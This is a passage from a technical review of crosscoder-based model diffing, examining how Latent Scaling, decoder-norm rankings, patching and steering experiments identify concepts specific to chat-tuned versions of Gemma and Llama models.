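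Many shared latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma have decoder vectors more than 25 degrees apart, so rotation is a practical concern even if few directions move by 60 degrees. Fitting the base direction freely in the regression would allow for rotation, but the best-fitting vector would also include every other concept that usually appears on the same tokens.

The comparison also assumes that the two models share a coordinate system. This is plausible because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, and Chopra found that activations stayed highly similar to the original model's throughout training in all four fine-tuning tasks. However, Chopra fine-tuned a chat model, and the earlier training that produced it from the base model may have moved activations further. Average similarity can also stay high because of large components common to most tokens, even if the direction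 of a weaker concept rotates. Models trained separately have no shared coordinates, so *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* learns a linear map from one model's activations to the other's before transferring a direction.

### Selection, negative multipliers and sampling error

The choice of tokens can bias the comparison towards the chat model. For example, a latent's encoder might use only the chat model's activations, with a threshold of 1.2. Suppose the latent's concept has strength 1 in both models, and interference from other concepts adds or subtracts 0.5 independently in each. The latent then fires only when interference raises the chat reading to 1.5. The base readings on those tokens average 1.0, so the scaling ratio is 0.67 even though the concept is equally strong in both models. The bias should usually be smaller in practice, because a base model and its fine-tuned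 version process the same text in similar ways, so their interference is unlikely to be independent.

A multiplier can also be negative, which means the model's target tends to point away from the latent's direction when the latent fires. Minder and colleagues exclude latents with negative base multipliers. In their L1 crosscoder for Gemma, they removed 46 latents with negative multipliers in the reconstruction fit and one in the error fit. These latents usually had low maximum activations and explained little. The researchers suspect they result from complex interactions between latents.

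The paper reports that none of the BatchTopK crosscoder's latents had a negative base multiplier, but its table of interpretable latents includes many negative error ratios. Latent 70149 (requests for harmful instructions) has an error ratio of −0.01, and latent 20384 (stereotypes) has one of −0.10. Since the chat multiplier should be about 1, the base multipliers for these latents must have been negative.

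If the true value is zero, some estimates will be slightly negative, and removing them would discard some of the best candidates for new concepts. But a strongly negative ratio, such as −0.8, means that the base model has a substantial component in the opposite direction, and the latent would still pass a test that only requires a ratio below 0.2. The table avoids this problem by ranking latents by the absolute value of each ratio.

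Ratios are less reliable for rare latents. Minder and colleagues used 50 million tokens for the Gemma fits, so a latent that fires once per million tokens would give only 50 observations. If its activation is always 1 and the base projections have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the base multiplier is $2/\sqrt{50}\approx0.28$, larger than the cut-off of 0.2. For a latent that fires once per 10,000 tokens, the standard error is about 0.03. Both figures assume independent tokens, but tokens from the same conversation are correlated. Confidence intervals based on resampling whole texts would show which latents are too close to a cut-off to classify.

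The cut-offs also vary between analyses. Dumas and colleagues fit whole activations and call a latent chat-only if its scaling ratio is 0.3 or less, but they also test a cut-off of 0.6. A latent with a ratio of 0.4 would count as chat-only only under the 0.6 cut-off. Minder and colleagues partly address this by counting how many latents pass at a range of cut-offs, so that comparisons between crosscoders don't depend on a single one.

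Latent Scaling can only test the latents it is given, so changing the cut-off does not help with a concept that has no latent. Kassem and colleagues argue that after narrow fine-tuning, the concepts that matter most for behaviour contribute little to reconstruction. An ordinary crosscoder may therefore never learn latents for them.

### The check against reconstruction error and the cost

Minder and colleagues checked their ratios in the L1 crosscoder by measuring the fraction of each model's mean squared error that each scaled latent removed. They divided the base model's fraction by the chat model's and found that the result correlated strongly with both the error ratio and the reconstruction ratio.

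This correlation follows almost entirely from the algebra. If the original error is the error with $\beta=0$, substituting the best $\beta$ into the sum of squares reduces it by $\beta^2\|\mathbf{d}\|_2^2\sum_i f_i^2$. The ratio of improvements is therefore

$$\frac{\text{improvement}^{\text{base}}}{\text{improvement}^{\text{chat}}}=\nu^2\cdot\frac{\sum_i\|\mathbf{y}_i^{\text{chat}}\|_2^2}{\sum_i\|\mathbf{y}_i^{\text{base}}\|_2^2}$$

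The last factor is the same for every latent when the target is the reconstruction, and nearly the same when it is the error. The check can reveal a programming mistake, but it is not independent evidence that the ratios measure the presence of a concept. It also helps in interpreting the size of a ratio. If the targets are equally large in both models, a latent with a ratio of 0.25 reduces the base model's error by a sixteenth as much as it reduces the chat model's.

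Minder and colleagues estimate that fitting the multipliers takes about six hours on one H100 GPU for each crosscoder. Collecting the activations takes eight H100 hours per model, and training a crosscoder takes ten hours on an older A100. These estimates are for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Llama 3.1 8B required 150–200% more compute, and the researchers used only 10 million tokens for its fits.

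In principle, one pass through the text is enough for all latents, because the closed form needs only running sums. A program can compute the ordinary error once per token and reuse it for every latent's error target, because leaving latent $j$ out of the reconstruction is the same as adding its contribution back to that error, $\mathbf{y}_i^{\varepsilon,m}=\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{m}(x_i)+f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{m}$.

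## Measurements on five pairs of models

The loss functions allow false chat-only latents but do not determine how many a trained crosscoder contains. Minder and colleagues counted them, first in Gemma 2 2B and then in four other pairs of models.

The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders for Gemma were trained on layer 13 activations from 100 million tokens each of web text and chat logs. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active on a typical token, so neither could improve its reconstruction simply by using more latents. The researchers fitted the Latent Scaling multipliers on 50 million of the training tokens.

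The two crosscoders differed in their sparsity rule and in the starting lengths of their decoder vectors, since training converged well only with different lengths, 0.05 for L1 and 1.0 for BatchTopK. On held-out text, the BatchTopK crosscoder explained 88.1% of the variance in the base model's activations and 87.0% in the chat model's, compared with 83.6% and 84.9% for L1. Complete Shrinkage of base decoder vectors would explain why the L1 crosscoder reconstructed the base model's activations slightly worse than the chat model's, but such a small gap could have other causes.

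Two of the other pairs are the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the remaining two, the starting model had already been fine-tuned. Meditron3-Gemma2-2B is a medical version of Gemma's chat model, and Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B is a DeepSeek reasoning model trained further with reinforcement learning.

### Error rates by pair

A latent in this table counts as false if its Δnorm is at least 0.9 but its ν is above 0.6.

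| Models compared | L1: exclusive by norm | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive by norm | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and Meditron | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | No latents to test |
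| DeepSeek reasoning model and Nemotron | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | No latents to test |

With an L1 crosscoder, between half and nearly all of the latents that look new by decoder norm are substantially present in the model before fine-tuning.

In Gemma, the ratio above 0.6 must usually be the reconstruction ratio, because the error ratios of the L1 chat-only latents reach only about 0.5. The 67.1% therefore mostly reflects Latent Decoupling. It leaves out many cases of Complete Shrinkage, because a latent with an error ratio of 0.4 is not counted as false here even though it fails the test for chat-specific latents, so some of the other 32.9% are not chat-specific.

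A high reconstruction ratio can also come from an unrelated concept that overlaps with the latent's direction. If this were common in Gemma, it should affect the BatchTopK crosscoder too, but only three of its 134 chat-only latents have a reconstruction ratio above 0.43. The comparison is imperfect because L1 latents that respond to several unrelated kinds of text may overlap with more concepts.

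The reasoning pair has the highest rate, 98.3%, but this is calculated from only 59 latents. The share of false labels depends on both the number of real differences between the models and the number of errors the crosscoder makes. The medical pair has about a ninth as many false latents as Gemma's base and chat pair (235 compared with 2,132), but its false share is much higher because so few of its latents pass.

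Minder and colleagues report a 0.0% error rate for BatchTopK on the same two pairs, but that rate covers zero latents, so it is not evidence of accuracy. The Llama 3.2 1B rate is also uncertain, since one more false latent among the 17 would raise it from 11.8% to 17.6%. The best evidence that BatchTopK reduces errors comes from Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B, although about one in seven of the Llama 3.1 8B labels is still false. The researchers fitted the Llama 3.1 8B multipliers on only 10 million tokens, so its ratios are noisier than Gemma's.

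### Latents that the norm cut-off misses

Minder and colleagues also counted the latents whose error and reconstruction ratios both fall below a given cut-off. For a fair comparison, they say they took all the L1 latents with a Δnorm of at least 0.9 and as many BatchTopK latents from the top of the Δnorm ranking. The last column gives the size of that pool.

| Models compared | Crosscoder | Below 0.2 | Below 0.4 | Below 0.6 | Below 0.8 | Stated pool |
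|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 301 | 979 | 2,035 | 3,269 | 3,176 |
| | L1 | 13 | 201 | 982 | 2,970 | 3,176 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BatchTopK | 382 | 1,263 | 2,073 | 2,848 | 2,442 |
| | L1 | 234 | 765 | 1,594 | 2,440 | 2,442 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | BatchTopK | 137 | 517 | 1,109 | 1,990 | 1,844 |
| | L1 | 24 | 236 | 790 | 1,330 | 1,844 |
| Medical pair | BatchTopK | 13 | 55 | 158 | 529 | 246 |
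| | L1 | 7 | 21 | 35 | 204 | 246 |
| Reasoning pair | BatchTopK | 0 | 2 | 22 | 127 | 59 |
| | L1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 24 | 59 |

In all five pairs, more BatchTopK latents have ratios below 0.8 than the stated pool contains, so these counts must cover more latents than described, perhaps the whole dictionary. Some L1 counts have a similar problem. In the medical pair, only 11 of the 246 exclusive latents are not false, but 35 latents have ratios below 0.6. Either the L1 counts also include latents outside the exclusive group, or the two tables use different versions of the ratio. If the counts cover both dictionaries in full, the comparison is still fair for Gemma, where the dictionaries are the same size, but it is not limited to the latents ranked highest by norm.

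The Gemma row also shows that the norm cut-off misses latents. The BatchTopK crosscoder has 301 latents with both ratios below 0.2 but only 134 chat-only latents, so at least 167 of the 301 lack the chat-only label. The true number is probably about 250, because only about 50 chat-only latents can be among the 301. A chat-only latent for summary requests ranks 51st of the 134 on reconstruction ratio, and its ratio is already 0.20.

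The likely reason is that Δnorm uses the full length of the base decoder vector, whereas the error ratio uses only its component along the chat vector. Suppose the base vector is a fraction $\rho$ as long as the chat vector and lies at an angle $\theta$ to it. If training has found the best base vector without a penalty,

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}=1-\frac{\rho}{2},\qquad \nu^{\varepsilon}\approx\rho\cos\theta$$

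With $\rho=0.4$ and $\theta=70^\circ$, Δnorm is 0.80, so the latent isn't classed as chat-only, even though its error ratio is only 0.14. In Gemma, latent 38009, which fires after the model has refused a request, is close to the cut-off. Its Δnorm is 0.902, so its base vector is almost a fifth as long as its chat vector. Its error ratio is 0.025, which puts the two vectors at about 83 degrees. If the base vector were slightly longer, the latent would not be classed as chat-only, even though almost none of that vector lies along the chat direction.

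The additional latents may not all represent new concepts. A long base vector at a large angle could be the base model's own version of the concept, or come from other concepts that tend to occur on the same tokens.

### Agreement between Δnorm and the scaling ratios

Minder and colleagues report that, in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, Δnorm has a correlation of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. A high Δnorm should go with low ratios, so these are presumably the absolute values of negative correlations. They conclude that decoder norms are a valid proxy for chat-specificity in this crosscoder.

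The second correlation is partly expected, because both measures depend on $\rho$ when there is no penalty. It confirms that BatchTopK training left the base vectors close to their best lengths. The correlation with the reconstruction ratio is more informative, because other latents could have reconstructed the concept in the base model without changing the latent's own decoder norms.

In the L1 crosscoder, the two measures can give a latent almost opposite rankings. Latent 72073, which fires when the model has to reinterpret or clarify a request, has the 54th lowest error ratio among the 3,176 chat-only latents but ranks 3,143rd by Δnorm. Of the five L1 latents the researchers describe in detail, four rank below 2,500th by Δnorm. Raising the norm cut-off from 0.9 to 0.95 to exclude false latents would have discarded all four.

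### Twin latents in different contexts

The L1 crosscoder has 109 pairs of twin latents whose decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.9. These pairs are evidence of Latent Decoupling that does not depend on the scaling ratios, but they include at most 109 chat-only latents, about 5% of the number that Latent Scaling classifies as wrongly labeled chat-only. If the other wrong labels also come from decoupling, then in most cases either several latents must reconstruct the concept together in the base model, or the twins must have a cosine similarity of 0.9 or less.

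Twins should fire on the same text if they are one shared concept split in two. To check this, Minder and colleagues multiplied each latent's activation by its decoder length and found the highest value either twin reached. They counted values above 70% of this maximum as high, then calculated how often one twin was high while the other was below 30% of it. This measure, called *activation divergence*, is 0 if the twins are always high together and 1 if they never are.

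In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, and some pairs had scores close to 1. Other pairs overlapped substantially. The researchers think some pairs divide a concept that both models often use on the same tokens, while others represent a concept that both models encode in the same way but use in different contexts. In the second kind of pair, the chat-only latent represents a concept the base model already has, used in a new context.

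However, the score can also be high when twins fire in the same contexts but at different strengths. Suppose twins always fire together, but the base-only twin is a quarter as strong. If the chat-only twin peaks at 100, the base-only twin never exceeds 25, so it is below the 30% limit whenever the chat-only twin is high. The divergence is then 1, although both twins fire on the same tokens. Some of the 60% may therefore be concepts that chat training amplified. Measuring each twin against its own maximum would distinguish these from twins that fire in different contexts.

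In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent has a close twin, meaning a latent with Δnorm below 0.6 and a cosine similarity above 0.9 to it. If twins were as common as in the L1 crosscoder, about five of the 134 chat-only latents would have one, so their absence is modest evidence that BatchTopK reduces decoupling.

### Firing frequency and interpretability

In the L1 crosscoder, chat-only latents that fire more often tend to have higher scaling ratios. The rank correlation with firing frequency is 0.83 for the error ratio and 0.46 for the reconstruction ratio. The simple shrinkage calculation does not predict this, since its result does not depend on frequency. The correlation may arise because frequent latents mix several concepts, some of which the base model shares. This would fit the finding by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that competition for dictionary places favours frequent,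 polysemantic exclusive latents.

However, high frequency alone does not show that a latent is false. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, chat-only latents also fire more often than shared ones, but Minder and colleagues found no correlation between frequency and the ratios.

An automated test measured the interpretability of the latents. Llama 3.3 70B read texts on which a latent fired weakly, moderately and strongly, and wrote a description of what they had in common. The test measured how well this description distinguished new texts on which the latent fired from texts on which it did not. The non-firing texts were similar in meaning to the firing ones, which made the task harder than it would have been with random texts.

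The L1 latents with the highest scaling ratios scored significantly lower than those with the lowest ratios, which scored about as well as BatchTopK latents. The BatchTopK scores did not vary with the scaling ratios. These results support using Latent Scaling to choose which L1 latents to study. They are weaker evidence that the rejected latents are shared, because a clear concept split into twins should be as easy to describe as before. The low scores suggest that many of the worst-affected latents represent mixtures or fragments of concepts.

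Conversely, a latent can be easy to interpret without being specific to the chat model. The test covered the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δnorm. Most of these are not chat-only, and interpretability was about the same across the whole set.

### Results from other crosscoders

Minder and colleagues also applied Latent Scaling to the open replication crosscoder, which another group had trained on the same Gemma models, and found the same two errors. Of the replication's 265 chat-only latents, 17.7% had ratios within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents, but only 1.1% fell within the middle 50%. The error ratios were even higher than in Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder, which suggests more Complete Shrinkage.

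The 17.7% is not an error rate comparable to the 67.1% in the first table, because a latent can have a ratio well above 0.6 and still lie below most shared latents. The replication makes it unlikely that a mistake in one group's training code caused the errors, but it depends on the same measure of presence.

Kassem and colleagues still choose latents by decoder norm in their work on narrow fine-tuning. For each fine-tuned model, they test the three highest-ranked non-shared latents. This method always produces candidates, even for pairs like the medical and reasoning models, where no latent in a standard BatchTopK crosscoder reached a Δnorm of 0.9. Kassem and colleagues therefore rely on further experiments to show that the candidates matter.

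### Examples of chat-specific latents

The chat-only latents in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder include several that distinguish between kinds of refusal. Latent 70149 fires on the bomb question but not on stereotypes, and latent 20384 does the reverse. Latent 7736 responds to sensitive content more generally, with activations between 42 and 65 on all four of the researchers' test prompts. (The paper's summary table appears to swap the descriptions of latents 20384 and 24613. The test prompts support the description of 20384 given here.)

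| Latent | What it responds to | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Δnorm | Activations on template tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70149 | Requests for harmful instructions | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.936 | 27% |
| 20384 | Stereotypes about groups | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.918 | 32% |
| 38009 | The model has just refused | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.902 | 97% |
| 14350 | False statements by the user | −0.01 | 0.33 | 0.930 | 16% |
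| 62019 | False statements by the user | −0.02 | 0.22 | 0.953 | 48% |
| 2138 | Personal questions to the model | −0.02 | 0.43 | 0.918 | 28% |
| 6583 | Information the model cannot access | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.945 | 39% |
| 4622 | Requests for detailed answers | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.907 | 93% |

Minder and colleagues tested their descriptions of latents on similar prompts. Latent 2138 reaches 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". Latent 6583 reaches 52 when the user asks for the current gold price and stays at zero when the user asks what determines it. Latent 4622 falls from 82 for a detailed apple cake recipe to 20 for a "super short" one and zero for a recipe in one sentence. These contrasts support the descriptions more convincingly than a list of top-scoring texts would, although the researchers chose which latents to present.

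The error ratios are all close to zero, while the reconstruction ratios range from 0.06 to 0.43. The reconstruction ratio is highest for personal questions, possibly because the base model represents related ideas, such as emotions or questions addressed to "you", on the same tokens. The ratio alone can't distinguish this overlap from a weaker version of the concept.

On the tokens where latent 70149 fires, the base reconstruction contains about 22% as much of the latent's direction as the chat reconstruction, and the error fit adds almost nothing. The base model therefore has far less of this direction on those tokens than the chat model does. This partly answers whether the base model already had the concept of a harmful request.

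### New concepts and new uses of old ones

A low scaling ratio does not show whether the base model uses the same concept elsewhere. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues illustrated this using artificial activations for two models that had the same concepts. Each concept had a set probability of appearing in both models together. The crosscoder still stored concepts with a low probability as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model.

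Latent Scaling would not correct this, because it measures presence only on the tokens where the latent fires. A concept that rarely appears in both models together would get a low ratio, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had created it.

If a chat-only latent has a base-only twin that fires in other contexts, the base model already uses that direction. The L1 crosscoder has pairs that may fit this description, but a search for twins of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents found none. This result makes it more plausible that the chat model has new directions, but the search would miss a base concept that had rotated by more than 26 degrees, one that several latents reconstruct together, or one too rare to have its own latent.

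Template tokens, the markers that separate turns in a conversation, further complicate the question. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on these tokens. Pretraining data presumably contained few of them, so training did little to make the base model collect information about a request there. The base model might instead represent the same concept on the last word of the request, where the latent doesn't fire and Latent Scaling doesn't measure. Cao and colleagues' classifiers for harmful requests also gave very different results depending on the token.

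A more direct check would be to project the base model's activations onto the latent's chat vector across a large body of text, including tokens where the latent is inactive. Texts with high projections would need to be examined as closely as the latent's own examples, because interference from other concepts could also produce high projections. If those texts clearly shared the latent's theme, chat training would have extended an existing concept to new contexts.

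Kassem and colleagues add and subtract a latent's decoder vector in both the base model and the fine-tuned one to see how behaviour changes. If the base model then shows the behaviour associated with fine-tuning, its later layers can already respond to that direction. But its earlier layers may never produce that direction, so this result would not show that the base model had used the concept before.

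## Intervention experiments on latents ranked by each measure

Latent Scaling estimates how strongly a latent's direction is present in each model's activations. But a direction can be much stronger in the chat model and still have little effect on its answers. Minder and colleagues therefore tested whether the latents that look most specific to the chat model also account for its behaviour. They added those latents to the base model's activations and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's.

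### The patching test

The base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B first process the same conversation up to layer 13, the layer the crosscoder covers. For a chosen set $S$ of latents, the researchers take the base model's activation and add what those latents contribute to the chat reconstruction:

$$\mathbf{h}_S=\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}+\sum_{j\in S}f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They put this vector in place of the chat model's own activation and let the chat model's remaining layers predict the next token. Interpretability researchers call such a substitution *patching*. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which they compare with the unpatched chat model's probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

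$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p^{\text{chat}})=\sum_t p_S(t)\,\log\frac{p_S(t)}{p^{\text{chat}}(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the hybrid gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.51. If a patch changes the hybrid's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04, a reduction of about 91%.

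The gap is the divergence with no latents added. Even then, the chat model's later layers run the second half of the computation, so the starting point is a hybrid of the two models, not the base model. The test can't detect changes that chat training made only in the later layers. The latent activations $f_j(x)$ also come partly from the chat model, so each patch adds information about when a latent should fire as well as its direction.

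### What happens when the concept is already present

The formula adds the chat model's contribution without removing anything from the base activation. This is correct for a concept that the base model lacks. If the base model already contains the concept, the patch counts it twice. The next table shows this for a concept that has strength 1 in the chat model and that the latent reconstructs perfectly.

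| Base strength | Distance from the chat model before the patch | Strength after the patch | Distance after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The patch brings the activation closer to the chat model's only if the base strength is less than half the chat strength (a scaling ratio below 0.5). A latent can therefore fail the test either because its direction has no influence on the output or because the direction is influential but already present, so that doubling it does harm.

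Subtracting the latent's base contribution, $f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$, would prevent the doubling for an ordinary shared latent, but not for a false chat-only latent, because its base decoder vector is close to zero even though the base activation contains the concept. Adding only the measured difference, $(\beta_j^{\text{chat}}-\beta_j^{\text{base}})\,f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$, would make it easier to tell the two reasons for failure apart.

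The paper's formulas are inconsistent on this point. When $S$ contains every latent, the paper gives the patched activation as $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}$, the chat reconstruction plus the base model's reconstruction error. That requires subtracting the whole base reconstruction, which the formula for $\mathbf{h}_S$ doesn't do. If the researchers used both formulas as printed, the figure for all latents comes from a true replacement and the figures for smaller sets come from additions, so the first is not a strict upper limit for the others.

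### Results on 512 conversations

Minder and colleagues ran the test on 512 conversations, with user requests from a public dataset and answers from the chat model. They averaged the divergence over whole answers and separately over the second to tenth tokens, which they call the first nine. They left out the first token to keep a later comparison fair. Without any patch, the divergence was more than three times as large on these nine tokens as over whole answers. This makes sense because the opening words usually determine whether an answer complies or refuses, and later tokens follow from the earlier ones.

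Replacing all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% on the first nine tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gave almost identical figures, so both capture about the same amount of the behavioural difference, but they divide it very differently among their latents.

To compare the rankings, the researchers took the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δnorm. They split each pool in half, once by Δnorm and once by Latent Scaling, and patched in each half separately.

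In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half of latents by Δnorm closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens, and the bottom half closed 6%. This supports Δnorm as a useful ranking across a broad range of scores. Only 134 of these latents are chat-only, so more than 90% of the top half falls below the 0.9 cut-off, and the result doesn't test the chat-only label in particular.

In the L1 crosscoder, the half of the latents with higher Δnorm did no better than the half with lower Δnorm, and in some comparisons did worse. Splitting the same latents by Latent Scaling produced a clear difference, and on the first nine tokens the better half came close to the best BatchTopK half. These results fit the earlier finding that about two-thirds of these latents are false by the scaling ratio. The L1 crosscoder contains latents that matter for chat behaviour, but its decoder norms don't identify them.

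Part of this success follows from the design of the test. A patch counts latents with high scaling ratios twice, so they should do badly even if their directions are important. But the design doesn't guarantee the result. If the ratios were mostly noise, the two halves would have contained similar mixtures of latents and performed alike. And if the low-ratio latents had no influence on the output, adding them would not have closed the gap.

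The ranking could probably be improved. It adds each latent's rank by error ratio to its rank by reconstruction ratio. A perfect twin has the lowest possible error ratio and one of the highest reconstruction ratios, so it ends up near the middle of the list, even though the base model fully contains its concept. Ordering latents by the worse of their two ranks would move such twins to the bottom.

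Minder and colleagues repeated the L1 experiment on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that was also part of the crosscoder's training data. They found the same pattern, with much narrower confidence intervals. Other models wrote the answers in that collection, so Gemma's chat model was predicting text it would not have produced.

### Reconstruction-error and template-token controls

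A crosscoder's reconstruction leaves out part of each activation, and the missing part may affect behaviour. To measure this effect, Minder and colleagues added the chat model's reconstruction error to the base model's reconstruction, giving $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{chat}}$. This patch transfers only the part of the difference between the two models' activations that the dictionary did not capture.

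Over whole answers, the error closed slightly more of the gap than the full set of latents did, but on the first nine tokens it did more than twice as badly. The dictionary thus captures a good deal of what shapes the start of an answer, but much less of what distinguishes the models later. This seriously limits a search for new concepts, because no ranking of latents, by norm or by Latent Scaling, can find a difference that is in the error.

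The latents and the error can each close about 60% of the same gap because the divergence isn't proportional to the distance between activations. If it grows with the square of the distance, a patch that covers half the distance removes 75% of the divergence, and so does a patch that covers the other half. For the same reason, closing 50% of the gap doesn't mean that a set of latents contains half of what chat training changed.

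The second control concerns template tokens. Many of the latents with low scaling ratios fire mainly on these tokens, so they could succeed more because of where they fire than because of the concepts they represent. Minder and colleagues built a patch that takes the chat model's complete activation on template tokens and the base model's activation everywhere else, without using a dictionary.

This left a divergence of 0.239 over whole answers and 0.507 on the first nine tokens, which matches or slightly improves on adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. A handful of tokens per conversation therefore carries much of the chat model's behaviour. The researchers take this as further evidence that template tokens matter, but note that a considerable part of the gap remains.

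The control also weakens the case that the individual latents are the right units. Anything that transfers enough of the chat activation on template tokens should score well, whether or not it corresponds to a concept. It would be useful to compare the latents with low scaling ratios to a random set that fires as often and as strongly on those tokens. If the latents with low scaling ratios still did better, the advantage would have to come from their directions.

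### Steering with refusal latents

Patching tests hundreds of latents together. To examine single latents, Minder and colleagues steered the chat model at layer 13 by adding a fixed multiple of one chat decoder vector at each position $i$ of the user's prompt:

$$\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{chat}}\leftarrow\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{chat}}+\alpha\,f_j^{\max}\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Here $f_j^{\max}$ is the latent's highest activation on held-out text and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. The intervention steered only the prompt and its template tokens, because these latents normally fire there. The model then answered without further steering.

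The cheese refusal produced with latent 70149 (requests for harmful instructions) needed only $\alpha=1$. Latent 20384 (stereotypes about groups) needed $\alpha=5$ on the same question. With that latent, the model warned that stereotypes about the topic are harmful and that people should not be reduced to them, then said "let's talk about the process of making cheese". In both cases the model then gave some of the information, which the researchers describe as self-repair.

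The latents' directions carry the content that their descriptions suggest. The difference between the two answers is better evidence of this than the refusals themselves, because a large enough disturbance might make a chat model refuse almost anything, but it would be unlikely to produce a lecture on stereotypes in reply to a question about cheese. The intervention strengths are far from natural, though. Even at $\alpha=1$, every token of the prompt receives the latent's highest observed value, and at $\alpha=5$ it receives five times that value.

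The experiment leaves open whether the base model's activations already contain these directions.

### Latent Scaling on ordinary sparse autoencoders

Dumas and colleagues applied Latent Scaling to three kinds of sparse autoencoder, using the same formula for $\beta$ as for a crosscoder. Only the sources of the latent activations $f_i$ and the direction $\mathbf{d}$ differ.

| Dictionary | Input for the latent activations $f_i$ | Direction $\mathbf{d}$ |
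|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | Both models' activations | Chat decoder vector |
| Chat SAE | Chat activations | Decoder vector learned from the chat model |
| Difference SAE | Chat activations minus base activations | Decoder vector learned from the differences |
| Base SAE | Chat activations | Decoder vector learned from the base model |

The difference SAE changes what a ratio can mean. Because $\beta$ is linear in the activations, subtracting the base multiplier from the chat multiplier gives the multiplier for the difference between them. If the latent reconstructs that difference well, this is about 1, so

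$$\nu=\frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}\approx\frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{base}}+1}$$

A concept that rises from 0 to 1 has a ratio of 0, and one that rises from 1 to 2 has a ratio of 0.5. One that rises from 10 to 12 has a ratio of 0.83, since the base model already contained most of it. If a concept weakens from 1 to 0.5, the difference points opposite to the concept's direction, so both multipliers are negative and the ratio is 2. A difference SAE can have a latent for any change, so Latent Scaling is still needed to distinguish new directions from amplified or weakened ones.

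Dumas and colleagues found many more interpretable chat-specific latents with both the chat SAE and the difference SAE than with the crosscoder. These latents fired about as often as shared ones, whereas a crosscoder's chat-specific latents fire unusually often. The researchers attribute this high frequency to the crosscoder's bias toward shared latents. A concept found in only one model has to be exceptionally useful to get its own latent, which favours frequent concepts.

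The base SAE was the exception, as its supposedly chat-specific latents were not interpretable. This SAE learned all its directions from the base model, so a low ratio can only indicate an old direction that appears in the chat model on tokens where the base model lacks it. Had these latents been interpretable, the base SAE would have been a natural tool for finding old concepts in new contexts.

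Dumas and colleagues contrast this failure with OpenAI's success in ranking a base model's latents by how much they rose after fine-tuning. They suggest that the difference may be explained by template tokens, by the quality of their own SAE, or by chat training changing the model too much for the method to work. They also trained their SAE on a mixture of pretraining text and chats, while OpenAI used only pretraining text. OpenAI also filtered its latents by steering them, which may be essential. No experiment separates these explanations.

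### How much of the behavioural gap each dictionary closes

Dumas and colleagues used the same kind of patch to compare the dictionaries. For the crosscoder, they added the full reconstructed difference, $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}}-\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}$, to the base activation, subtracting the base reconstruction to avoid counting shared concepts twice. This closed 60% of the gap, as did patching with the crosscoder's error. For the difference SAE, the reconstruction closed 88% and the error only 30%.

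The difference SAE did this while explaining 82% of the variance in its training data, compared with 91% for the chat SAE. These percentages are not directly comparable because they refer to different targets. The researchers nevertheless suggest that part of the difference between the models' activations is noise that doesn't affect behaviour, and that the difference SAE ignores this noise.

The patch with 88% recovery used every latent regardless of its scaling ratio, so it does not test Latent Scaling. Further patches therefore used only latents with ratios below 0.3 or below 0.6. At these cut-offs, the crosscoder and the chat SAE closed around 10–20% of the gap, compared with 40–60% for the difference SAE.

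The difference SAE also had far more latents below each cut-off, but its larger dictionary is not the main reason for its lead. As a control, Dumas and colleagues trained a difference SAE with only 2,304 latents, one for each dimension of the activation, and still let 100 of them fire per token. Its latents with ratios below 0.3 closed 37% of the gap, those with ratios below 0.6 closed 55%, and all of its latents together closed 82%.

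The difference SAE has another advantage that the control does not remove: all 100 of its active latents describe how the models differ, while the crosscoder uses most of its 100 to describe what they share. The difference SAE also trains directly on the quantity that the patch transfers. A crosscoder makes a separate error in reconstructing each model, and these errors can obscure a small difference when one reconstruction is subtracted from the other. These are good practical reasons to prefer a difference SAE for this purpose, but they do not make its latents more likely to represent concepts that the base model lacks.

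### Measures of relevance that skip presence

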